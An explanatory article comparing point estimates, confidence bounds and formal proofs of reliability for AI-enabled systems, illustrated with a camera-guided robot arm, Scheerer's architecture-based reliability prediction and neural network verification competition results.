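# Formal Guarantees, Reliability Estimates and Reliability Bounds for AI-Enabled Systems

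## What reliability, proof and bounds mean for a system with a learned component

An AI-enabled system combines at least one component trained from data with conventional software or hardware. Examples include driver-assistance systems, programs that read medical scans, and robots that use a camera to locate parts. Engineers can describe how far people can trust such a system in three ways. They can estimate its probability of failure from a model of how its parts work together, prove mathematically that it meets a stated property, or calculate upper and lower limits between which its reliability must lie. All three can lead to a statement that failures are rare, but the engineer is claiming something different in each case.

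An unfenced robot arm might work beside people on an assembly line. A camera films the space that the arm can reach, and a neural network reports whether the images show a hand. When the network reports one, conventional software brakes the arm. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) describes a similar system, a camera-guided arm that assembles parts next to human workers. If its network fails to detect a body part, the planning software may compute a path that runs into the worker.

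Factories have begun to try such arrangements. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an unfenced robot cell on an electric-motor production line in Pohang, South Korea, where it produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Their safety monitor is a neural network that takes input from a laser scanner instead of a camera. The robot slows down when the network detects an object in an outer zone and makes a protective stop when it detects one in an inner zone.

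### The learned component

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For the arm, the calculation starts from the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple step such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. The final result is a score, and the software treats a score above some threshold as "hand". A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the scores agree with the labels people gave a large set of example images.

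This is why the network has no complete written specification. An engineer can specify that the braking software must cut the motor power within a set number of milliseconds after the stop signal arrives. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) consider it hard, perhaps impossible, to write an equivalent specification for a module that tells humans from other objects. Such a specification would have to state, in terms of pixels, which of all possible images show a hand, including hands in gloves, hands half hidden behind a motor housing and hands in bad light. If engineers could write that rule, they would hardly need to train a network. They use labelled examples instead, which cover only the images that somebody collected.

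During a test, a person can look at the image and say whether the network was right. Software testers call a means of judging outputs an oracle, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as arising when checking a test result is extremely difficult or impossible. The problem is harder on the production line, because nobody inspects each image as it arrives. If the network reports an empty workspace, the braking software cannot check that report without another source, such as a second sensor, which would help but could also miss a hand. The system therefore cannot determine whether its learned component is currently wrong, which Scheerer calls the hidden state problem.

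### Failure, demand and operational profile

A reliability claim needs a definition of failure. For the arm, a failure occurs when a hand enters its reach and the arm does not stop in time. A needless stop annoys the operator and reduces output, but it is not a failure under this definition. Engineers who care about output would make a separate claim about it.

A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, here one entry of a hand into the arm's reach. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) notes that reliability can be assessed over other units, such as per image for a classifier, or per scenario, trip, mile or hour for autonomous vehicles. An error rate per image is not the same as a failure rate per entry, because a hand moving into the arm's reach appears in many successive images, and a network that misses one of them may still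 trigger the brake in time.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in use. The most detailed version assigns a probability to every input, which is rarely practical. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a coarser version, which divides the demands into a limited number of kinds and gives each a probability. For the arm, the kinds might be bare hands by day, gloved hands by day, bare hands under night lighting, and so on.

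With these pieces in place, the failure probability per demand, or pfd, is a sum over all possible inputs:

pfd = Σ p(x) × F(x)

Here x is one possible demand, including everything that affects the outcome, such as the images, the light and the position of the arm. The operational profile gives p(x), the probability that the next demand is x. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails, and reliability per demand is one minus that sum.

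Probability applies even to a network with fixed weights, which is deterministic and always produces the same score for the same image. According to Zhao, the uncertainty arises because nobody knows in advance which demands will come or has a full list of the demands on which the system fails.

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same sum from a different starting point, generalisation error, which is the share of wrong answers on inputs beyond the training examples. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write that error as a sum weighted by the operational profile and equate it with pfd. The two are equal for a classifier on its own, provided that every wrong answer counts as a failure, but not for the arm, where brakes, software and repeated images can prevent a wrong answer from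 injuring a hand.

Because p(x) appears in the formula, the same system can have different failure probabilities for different users. Zhao reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the failure probability is about 13%. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 41%.

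Counting faults doesn't establish a system's reliability either. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao describes, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

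### Formal verification

Formal verification, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property that the system should have. It returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the tool typically supplies a counterexample, which is a specific sequence of events that violates the property. If the answer is yes, some tools also supply a proof that others can check. A formal guarantee is such a proof, and it covers every case that the models and the property include.

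For the arm, the system model would contain the weights of the network, the logic of the braking software and the physics of the moving arm. The environment model would describe where hands can come from, how fast they move and what the camera records when they do. The property might read: whenever a hand is within reach, the arm comes to rest before it touches the hand. A counterexample would be a particular approach of a particular hand, with the images that go with it, during which the arm keeps moving. (The techniques that deal with the network itself cope only with networks of modest size, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025).)

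The inputs do not include an operational profile. The environment model specifies which events are possible, but it need not specify how often they occur. In conventional verification, engineers usually make this model deliberately include more behaviour than the real surroundings can produce, so that a proof covering all the modelled behaviour also covers the real behaviour. The extra behaviour also causes false alarms, and Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in rush-hour traffic there would be so many that verification becomes useless in practice.

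They propose to deal with the missing specification by stating the property for the whole system instead of for the network. For example, "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and mentions no learned component. The property of the arm above follows this advice. Part of the difficulty remains, because a proof about the complete arm still needs models that connect a real hand with the pixels the network receives. The environment model therefore has to describe what a hand can look like, which is hard to specify.

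### Four claims about the arm

An engineer could make four claims about the arm before the first shift. The figure of one in 1,000 is only illustrative.

1. A point estimate: the arm fails to stop on one demand in 1,000.
2. A confidence bound: the arm fails on at most one demand in 1,000, a limit calculated from test results by a procedure that goes wrong in at most 5% of cases.
3. A sound bound on a probability: given the stated model of the arm and the stated operational profile, it follows by calculation that the arm fails on at most one demand in 1,000.
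4. A proof that no failure occurs: given the stated models of the arm and its surroundings, the arm stops in time for every hand.

Taken literally, the point estimate is false whenever the true pfd differs from one in 1,000 by any amount, which is nearly always. People who use estimates mean that the truth lies somewhere near, but the estimate alone contains no indication of how near. Kim and colleagues counted 2 failures in 324 cable insertions and soldering operations and reported a success rate of 99.4%. With the same underlying rate, another run of that length could easily have ended with no failures, or with four. (Their figure concerns the soldering work and not the protective stop.)

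A confidence bound can be false even when the engineer has done everything correctly, because the test may happen to draw an unusually easy set of demands. The 5% limits how often the bound is wrong for this reason, but only if, as Zhao sets out, the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, the system stays the same throughout, and the oracle judges the outcomes accurately. Two thousand trials with one volunteer under one lamp contain far less information than two thousand independent trials. If the engineer treats the volunteer's trials as independent, the true chance of a wrong bound may be well above 5%.

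If the calculation is correct, the sound bound can be wrong about the real arm only because the model or the profile is wrong, not because of bad luck. For example, if the stated profile includes almost no work under night lighting and the factory then adds a night shift, the real failure probability may exceed the bound, even though the bound still follows from its premises.

Similarly, the proof of no failure becomes false in use when an event occurs that the models leave out. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts with a controller that provably keeps a road vehicle safe as long as perception is perfect. The guarantee no longer holds once a neural network supplies the perception, because fog, for example, may lead the network to misplace the lane. Likewise, a proof that the arm always brakes in time after a detection does not cover hands that the network fails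 to detect.

### The average and every single case

A single missed hand on the factory floor would show that the models used in the proof of no failure do not fit the factory. It would be compatible with all the other claims, because they allow some failures. Pfd is an average over the operational profile, whereas a formal guarantee usually covers every input in some set. In symbols, the bounds on probability limit the sum Σ p(x) × F(x), while the guarantee is that F(x) = 0 for each x in the set.

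If the set contains every demand that can occur, the guarantee makes pfd zero for every operational profile over those demands. The engineer does not need to know how often workers wear gloves. This is a considerable advantage, because it is hard to predict how a system will be used before anyone has used it.

An average, however, can hide a group of cases in which the system always fails. If one hand in 10,000 wears a dark, oily glove and the network misses every such hand, these misses add only one in 10,000 to the pfd. The system could still meet the claim of one in 1,000, even though the arm fails every time for the one worker who wears such gloves.

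But a statement about every input is only as useful as the property it concerns. Much research on neural networks deals with robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust but unreliable. The same would be true of a network that answers "no hand" to every image. They also distinguish between whether any misclassified input exists near a given image and how likely one is, and they prefer to measure the likelihood because every practical application accepts some risk.

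Bensalem and colleagues describe two views of safety. One is that safety means knowing the exact boundary within which a system works. The other, which they share, is that safety for complex AI-enabled systems is a matter of probabilities. They consider a guarantee that excludes all failures infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. Their argument is strongest for open environments such as city streets. A factory cell with fixed lamps and a known floor plan is arguably better suited to proof, although even there an object that no one anticipated, such as a glove, may appear in front of the camera.

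The choice between these claims has legal consequences too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements that machinery must meet before its first use. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the Union's agency for safety at work. A summary by the European Parliament lists the products that an outside body must assess, including safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. The assessor has to decide on the basis of some claim before any record from normal operation exists. Engineers disagree about what they may claim at that stage. Some would present a failure probability estimated from a model of the whole system, others would accept only a proof, and a third group would offer a bound on the failure probability together with the assumptions behind it.

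## The case for estimating reliability from a model of the system

An engineer planning the robot cell has to settle most of its design before anyone can test it. The engineer must decide, for example, whether to monitor the workspace with one network or with three that vote, and whether to add a filter that brightens dark images before they reach the network or buy a better network. The engineer can't run two thousand trials until the arm is assembled, or prove anything about the braking program until it is written. But the engineer can model each design, assign failure probabilities to its parts and calculate which design would fail least often.

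The central work for this position is Max Scheerer's 2023 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Scheerer argues that changes become expensive once a system exists, yet engineers can usually observe qualities such as reliability and speed only when the system is running. For example, voting among several networks probably makes a car more reliable, but it also takes longer, and the delay may be too long for the car. Engineers already simulate software from a model of its architecture to estimate its speed, and Scheerer aims to let them do the same for the reliability of AI-enabled systems.

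According to Scheerer, formal guarantees hardly scale to complex networks. Testing finds errors that help with retraining, but it does not guarantee that the retrained network will work reliably. Some methods raise an alarm during operation when an input looks unlike the training data, but they do not specify what the system should do next. Scheerer therefore focuses on the rest of the system, where engineers can add "architectural safeguards" such as input filters and voting networks.

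The dissertation mentions regions of inputs for which a proof can show that a network's predictions are correct, so Scheerer's 2024 summary of it goes too far when it refers to the "unverifiable nature" of AI. But establishing such regions takes a lot of computation, and an engineer comparing six layouts in the first month of a project is unlikely to have them.

### Failure probabilities in the architecture

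The method extends PCM-Rel, an older KIT tool that predicts the reliability of conventional software. PCM-Rel works on an architecture model in the notation of the Palladio Component Model, so none of the program's components has to exist yet. The architecture model describes the components, the calls between them, the computers they run on and how people use the program.

According to KIT's *Reliability Prediction for Component-based Software Architectures*, engineers then add the ways each part can fail. A step of a calculation gets a probability of failing each time the program reaches it. A connection between two computers gets a probability of losing or corrupting a message. A piece of hardware gets a mean time to failure and a mean time to repair. If these are 150 hours and 8 hours for a processor, it is available 150/158 of the time, or about 95%. Engineers can also model recovery,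 such as a retry after a failed attempt.

PCM-Rel converts all this into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to the next. For the arm, the states might be "image taken", "hand detected", "stop signal sent" and "arm at rest", each with a small probability of moving to an extra state called "failure". The tool calculates the probability of reaching the end without failing. If detection fails with probability 0.01, braking fails with probability 0.001 and nothing else can go wrong, the system succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. PCM-Rel repeats the calculation for each combination of working and broken hardware and weights each result by the probability of that combination.

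KIT already lists image recognition among the calculations that naturally succeed less than 100% of the time, so an engineer could enter a single failure probability for the network. The right number is hard to find, because a network that works well in good light may do badly in poor light.

### A failure probability for each condition

Scheerer replaces the single number with a table, the sensitivity model. It gives the network's failure probability for every combination of a few observable factors, such as brightness and sensor noise. In symbols, the table contains

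P(X | φ₁, …, φₙ)

where X is either "success" or "failure" and φ₁ to φₙ are the values of the factors. Each factor has only a few levels. With three levels of brightness and three of noise, the table has nine rows.

Engineers fill in the table by varying the inputs of a trained network and observing how often it goes wrong. If the surroundings change little, as in a fixed robot cell, an expert can estimate the values instead. Scheerer reuses existing techniques for this step and points out that no single technique suits every kind of network.

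The table stands in for the missing oracle. It cannot reveal whether the network is wrong about the image in front of it, but it gives the probability of an error on images of that kind. This spares the engineer from modelling all possible images. (For systems that monitor the factors during operation, Scheerer has to assume that the image contains no further information about whether the network is wrong once the factors are known.)

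The prediction then runs in a loop:

1. Choose one combination of factor values, such as low brightness and high noise.
2. Look up the network's failure probability for that combination.
3. Enter it in the architecture model.
4. Run PCM-Rel to obtain the reliability of the whole system under that combination.

After the last combination, the program averages the results:

R = Σ P(φ) × R(φ)

Here φ is one combination of factor values, P(φ) is its share of the demands, and R(φ) is the reliability PCM-Rel predicted for it. The formula has the same form as the sum for pfd, except that it groups the demands into conditions and gives each condition a probability instead of a 0 or 1.

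Each added factor multiplies the number of runs. Ten factors with three levels each would require 59,049 runs. Scheerer suggests using fewer levels or drawing combinations at random, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

### The robot arm in four conditions

For the arm, the factors might be the lighting and whether the worker wears gloves. The values below are invented. For simplicity, we assume the brakes and the conventional software never fail, so every failure comes from the network.

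| Condition | Share of demands | Failure probability | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand, day lighting | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Gloved hand, day lighting | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Bare hand, night lighting | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| Gloved hand, night lighting | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |

The contributions add up to a pfd of 0.0092, or about one failure in 109 demands. More than half of it comes from the rarest condition, so the engineer knows where an improvement would matter most. The total is a point estimate and depends heavily on that row. If the true failure probability for gloved hands at night were 0.20, the pfd would be 0.0142.

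An engineer could also average the table first and run PCM-Rel once with 0.0092. Scheerer mentions this shortcut but keeps the loop because the separate results show which conditions cause trouble. The loop can also be more accurate. Suppose the camera takes a second look, the arm fails only if the network misses the hand both times, and the two looks fail independently within each condition. The loop squares each failure probability before averaging and gives a pfd of about 0.00056. The shortcut squares the average and gives about 0.00008, which is too low by a factor of more than six because the two misses are not independent across conditions. Both are far more likely when a gloved hand enters at night.

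### Filters and voting networks

To compare safeguards, the engineer marks the network in the architecture model and chooses a template. A program then inserts the extra components and adjusts the calculation.

An input filter changes how often each condition reaches the network but leaves the network's table unchanged. Suppose a filter brightens night images so well that the network performs on 60% of them as it does by day. The shares of the four conditions become 0.76, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.02, and the pfd falls from 0.0092 to about 0.0054.

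For voting networks, the template replaces the single network with several networks and a component that combines their answers, by majority or by averaging. The engineer then needs a new table for the group as a whole, which cannot safely be derived from the networks' separate tables because networks often make mistakes on the same images. If the group halved every failure probability, the pfd would be 0.0046, slightly better than with the filter.

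### A study of steering angles

Scheerer applied the method to networks from the Udacity self-driving car challenge, in which teams trained networks to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. Chauffeur, which came third, extracts 100 features from each image and feeds the features of 100 images into a second network. Rambo, the runner-up, merges the results of three networks. A voting design averages the angles from Chauffeur and Rambo. Scheerer also included two hypothetical networks for comparison, one perfect and one always wrong.

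The factors were brightness (low, normal or strong) and blur (present or absent), which makes six conditions. For each of the contest's 5,614 test images, a program chose at random whether to blur it, change its brightness or do both. Scheerer then compared the predicted angles with the correct ones in each condition.

Because a steering angle is rarely exactly right, the study needed a rule for turning errors into a success probability. The rule uses the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors:

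success probability = 1 − RMSE / (20 × average RMSE)

The average is over Chauffeur, Rambo and the voting design. If the formula gives a negative result, the success probability is set to zero. On the original images, Chauffeur had an RMSE of 0.0577 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so its typical error was about 1.4 degrees. The average RMSE was 0.0522, and the rule gives Chauffeur a success probability of about 0.945.

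This number is an error score on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of images on which Chauffeur steers badly. Scheerer chose the factor of 20, and a factor of 40 would have halved every failure probability of the three designs without changing how the car steers.

Scheerer used published designs to build a model of a self-driving car with six computers, then entered these scores into it. The proportions of images in each condition were also assumptions, such as 30% blurred and 40% with normal brightness.

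| Network | Success score across the six conditions | Predicted success of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 0.9248 to 0.9448 | 0.9170 |
| Rambo | 0.9365 to 0.9462 | 0.9242 |
| Average of Chauffeur and Rambo | 0.9523 to 0.9596 | 0.9372 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.9798 |

Scheerer had no record of real failures to compare with these predictions and knew of no similar tool. The study therefore tested whether the predictions were plausible. If the architecture stays the same, a more accurate network should lead to a higher predicted reliability, and the predictions followed this pattern both overall and in the separate conditions. Scheerer considers this sufficient because earlier work had already validated the core of PCM-Rel, which the method leaves unchanged.

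This test is weak, however, because the predictions could hardly have failed it. Each prediction in the table is within 0.001 of the network's average score multiplied by 0.9798, the figure for a car with a perfect network, and multiplying all the scores by the same number cannot change their order. The test shows that the program passes the scores on correctly, but not that a car with Rambo would complete 92.42% of its runs without a failure.

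The study makes a better case for comparing designs than for the numbers themselves. Adding Chauffeur to Rambo raised the predicted success by 0.0130. A filter that removes all blur raised it by only 0.0007, from 0.9242 to 0.9249. A different scaling factor would shrink or stretch both gains alike. The assumed shares do not decide the matter either, because the voting design has a higher score in its worst condition than Rambo has in its best. No filter that merely moves images from one condition to another could make up that difference. An engineer could therefore prefer voting on the basis of this model without believing any of its absolute figures, provided that the car has time to run both networks and that the voting component itself rarely fails. (In the study it never does.)

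### A robot that changes its own configuration

The same calculation can help engineers decide whether a system should adjust itself during operation. *Reliability Prediction of Self-Adaptive Systems Managing Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer and Reussner, 2021) had already addressed such systems. In the dissertation, Scheerer models an assembly robot that can switch on a noise filter or replace its standard detection network with a more robust but slower one.

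Scheerer assumed the values because there were too few images for a sensitivity analysis. Across nine combinations of brightness and noise, the standard network fails with a probability between 0.01 and 0.15, and the robust one between 0 and 0.05. The filter reduces high noise to medium in only 60% of cases.

A simulation then compared three strategies over 15,000 steps, with each earning at most one point per step for reliability. Leaving the system alone earned 13,659 points, reacting to unusual brightness or noise earned 13,832, and switching at random earned slightly more, 13,885. When the score also included response time, leaving the system alone came out best, with about 1.92 out of a possible 2, against 1.70 for the strategy that reacts to conditions. On these figures, engineers could avoid building a system that adapts. Scheerer cautions that the result could differ in a more changeable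 environment or with a score that favours reliability.

### Errors that pass from one component to the next

Both case studies model one learned component at a time and record the failure at that component. The harm may occur further along, when other components rely on a wrong prediction. One network may also take another's output as its input. Scheerer leaves such chains to future work but sketches two ways to handle them. Engineers could treat the whole chain as one network with one table, or include the earlier network's success or failure as a factor in the later network's table.

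Suppose the robot cell uses one network to restore dark images and another to find hands in them. The second network misses 1% of hands in good images and 20% in bad ones, and 5% of the restored images are bad. The second network therefore misses 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% of hands. An engineer who had tested it only on good images would expect 1%, about half the true rate.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, estimate such effects from simulated driving. In their three-stage example, a camera and a laser scanner collect data, networks detect objects in it, and a third stage locates those objects. A primary error arises within a component, as when a network misses a car in a clear image. A propagated error results from faulty input, as when the network misses the car because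 the image is noisy.

Existing records seldom help to separate primary errors from propagated ones. Pan and colleagues note that public data sets usually cover either single components or whole vehicles, so they do not show the connections between stages. Even in data from every stage, errors are not labeled as primary or propagated. Faulty input also makes a later error more likely but not certain. Statistical models that treat errors as independent do not apply, because errors in one stage trigger errors in the next.

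The researchers therefore cause errors on purpose. Their program intercepts the messages between components in a driving simulator and corrupts some of them, for example by deleting points from the laser scan or adding noise to an image. They choose the component, the time and the probability of each corruption, and then record the errors that follow in later stages.

Their statistical model splits each component's error rate over time into a part that comes from the component itself and a part triggered by earlier errors. It builds on a 2022 model by Pan and others, a multi-stage version of the Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The 2022 model allowed only one component per stage. A 2024 successor allowed several, but according to Pan and colleagues, neither work addressed how to fit the model efficiently to very large data sets.

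The 2026 method fits the model by repeating two steps until the estimated rates settle. It first calculates how likely each recorded error is to be a propagated one, given the current estimates, and then uses these probabilities to improve the estimates. To save computing time, it combines calculations on small parts of the data instead of treating all the errors at once. Pan and colleagues applied the method to the perception system of a simulated vehicle and report that it made accurate predictions and was efficient to compute.

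This approach needs a working simulation of the whole chain, so engineers can use it only later in a project than a comparison of architecture models, though still before a car is driven on the road. Its estimates also depend on how closely the simulator and the injected errors resemble real driving. Pan and colleagues use information from real-world tests to make the errors realistic, but they acknowledge that doubts about realism still limit how far engineers can rely on simulated data.

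## The case for formal proof, and how far it reaches

Scheerer's tables and the simulated errors of Pan and colleagues cover only inputs that somebody tried. Suppose the arm's network misses one hand in a million, always under the same odd combination of light and glove. An engineer who runs 10,000 random trials has a 99% chance of never seeing the failure. If the manufacturer sells a thousand cells, and each has to detect a thousand hands a day, the failure occurs somewhere among them about once a day.

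A proof does not depend on luck in this way, because it covers every input in its scope, including those nobody would have thought to try. The argument for proof is strongest when someone is deliberately looking for failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An operational profile estimated beforehand is of little use against such users, who choose inputs because they cause failures.

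### A proof about a very small network

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let x1 be the brightness of the part of the image where a hand might be, and x2 the brightness of the floor beside it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network calculates

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.8)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The first neuron responds to contrast and the second to glare. A score y above zero means "hand". The engineer wants to prove that y > 0 whenever x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

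The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h1 does too.
- x1 + x2 − 0.8 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1.
- y therefore lies between 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.1 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

This range includes negative numbers, so it proves nothing, but it does not show a failure either. The value −0.1 would require both h1 = 0.1, which happens only when x1 is 0.4, and h2 = 0.1, which happens only when x1 is 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both neurons receive the same x1.

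A method of this kind, called a relaxation, replaces the network's exact behaviour with a larger set of possibilities that is easier to calculate with. A tighter relaxation keeps track of the inputs and replaces the bend in h2 with a straight line above it. Over the range in question, h2 is never more than 0.25 × (x1 + x2 − 0.8) + 0.075. Substituting this line gives y ≥ 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.25, and the smallest value of this lower bound is 0. The engineer knows that y is never negative, but the property requires y to be greater than zero.

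Splitting the problem settles it. Either h2 is inactive, meaning that it outputs zero, or it is active.

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0.8, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at least 0.1.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8, then y = (x1 − x2) − 2·(x1 + x2 − 0.8) = 1.6 − x1 − 3·x2, which is at least 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.1.

One of the two cases applies to every input, so y is at least 0.1 throughout and the property holds.

Verification researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The program calculates a bound, splits the problem where the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each part that is still unresolved. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, and adding splitting can make a verifier for networks of this type complete as well. If the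 engineer had asked for y > 0.2, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, where y is 0.1.

The work grows with the number of cases. Only h2 needed a split here, because x1 − x2 is positive throughout. Each further neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

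### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The networks that made this field known had 300 neurons each. Katz, Barrett and colleagues analysed them with the verifier they described in *Reluplex* (2017). The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse.

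Reluplex treats the network and the negation of the desired property as one set of equations and inequalities. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the method temporarily lets a neuron's input and output disagree and repairs the disagreements as it goes. It splits a neuron into cases only when it has to, and in practice it often doesn't.

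The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. There are 186 questions, which come from checking ten properties on up to 45 networks each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 questions, each within the 116-second limit.

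VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, is the best available record of what these tools can do, because the organisers run all of them on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 13 verifiers and 24 sets. The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%.

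However, the "settled" properties include those refuted by counterexamples. The winner proved 1,982 properties, 59% of the total, and refuted 1,182. Its results varied greatly from one set to another.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved by the winner | Refuted by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
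| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Nearly a third of all the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, which raises the overall share. Size alone does not determine the difficulty. The winner left 77 questions open for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters but proved every property of the largest network, although some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the proposers had removed properties that a simple method could prove. The sets are therefore not random samples, and an engineer cannot use the table to predict results for a new network.

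Verifiers are programs and can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 verifiers drew at least one penalty for a wrong result or a missing counterexample. One of these, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 transformer properties. Nobody refuted any of these results, but the proposers had removed most images with counterexamples that an attack could find, so they warn that this set may not expose unsound answers. The organisers eventually want to require every verifier to supply a proof that another program can check.

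Rounding can also make a proved property fail on the actual machine. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds each result as it runs the network, and two computers may round differently. In the small network above, y is at least 0.1, so rounding could hardly change its sign, but a property that holds by a margin of one part in a billion might fail. Ladner and colleagues note that the verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

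### Robustness and correctness

Most of the image properties in the competition concern local robustness, which is robustness around one image with a known label. The limit on changes is typically 2/255, so every colour value can move by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was right and stayed right under every change of up to 2/255. It ran out of time on 6.6%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was right on only 57.2% of the images, and provably so on 35.5%. Requiring larger verified regions may therefore lead to a network that makes more mistakes.

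Such a proof covers only images that differ very slightly from one that somebody has already labelled. A gloved hand differs from a bare one by far more than two steps per pixel, so a proof about the bare hand doesn't cover the gloved one. Proofs about physical changes can be just as narrow. In one set of problems about cameras on indoor robots, the camera typically moves a hundredth of a millimetre or turns 0.00025 degrees. A camera bolted to a factory wall probably moves further than that whenever a truck passes. The winner settled 99 of the 100 questions in this set.

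The ACAS Xu properties are closer to the task because the five inputs describe the aircraft's situation. An engineer can state what the network should advise in terms of such numbers, but not in terms of pixels. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues deliberately use the word "properties" rather than "specifications" for what verifiers check.

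Daggitt (2025) divides the proof about a complete system into three parts, which for the arm might look like this:

1. An environment proof: if the camera and network together report every hand within a tenth of a second, the arm stops in time.
2. An embedding proof: if the network gives the right answer for every image in a certain set, then the camera and network together report every hand in time.
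3. A network proof: the network gives the right answer for every image in that set.

People can carry out the environment proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are designed for the network proof. The embedding proof is the hard one, because it requires a set of images that is certain to include whatever the camera records when a hand appears. Daggitt's outline has only question marks where the method for this proof would be.

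One way to attempt this is to replace the camera with a neural network. A competition problem proposed by Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak uses a generator network that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and has to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance. The winner settled 20 of 21 such questions. This property concerns the task and not just robustness, but it covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

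### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from networks to everything an AI system does in the world. They keep the structure of conventional verification, but a world model replaces the environment model and describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that others can audit.

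The proposal accepts guarantees weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary tests are at the lower levels. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that this probability is zero is a special case. At level 10, people can also read and check the proof. In some cases, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of an upper bound if it converges with more computing time.

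One argument for the need for theory comes from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4% per decade do so today, now that engineers understand the forces involved. This is a good argument for mathematical models but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers rely on measured strengths and safety margins and do not prove that a bridge can never fall.

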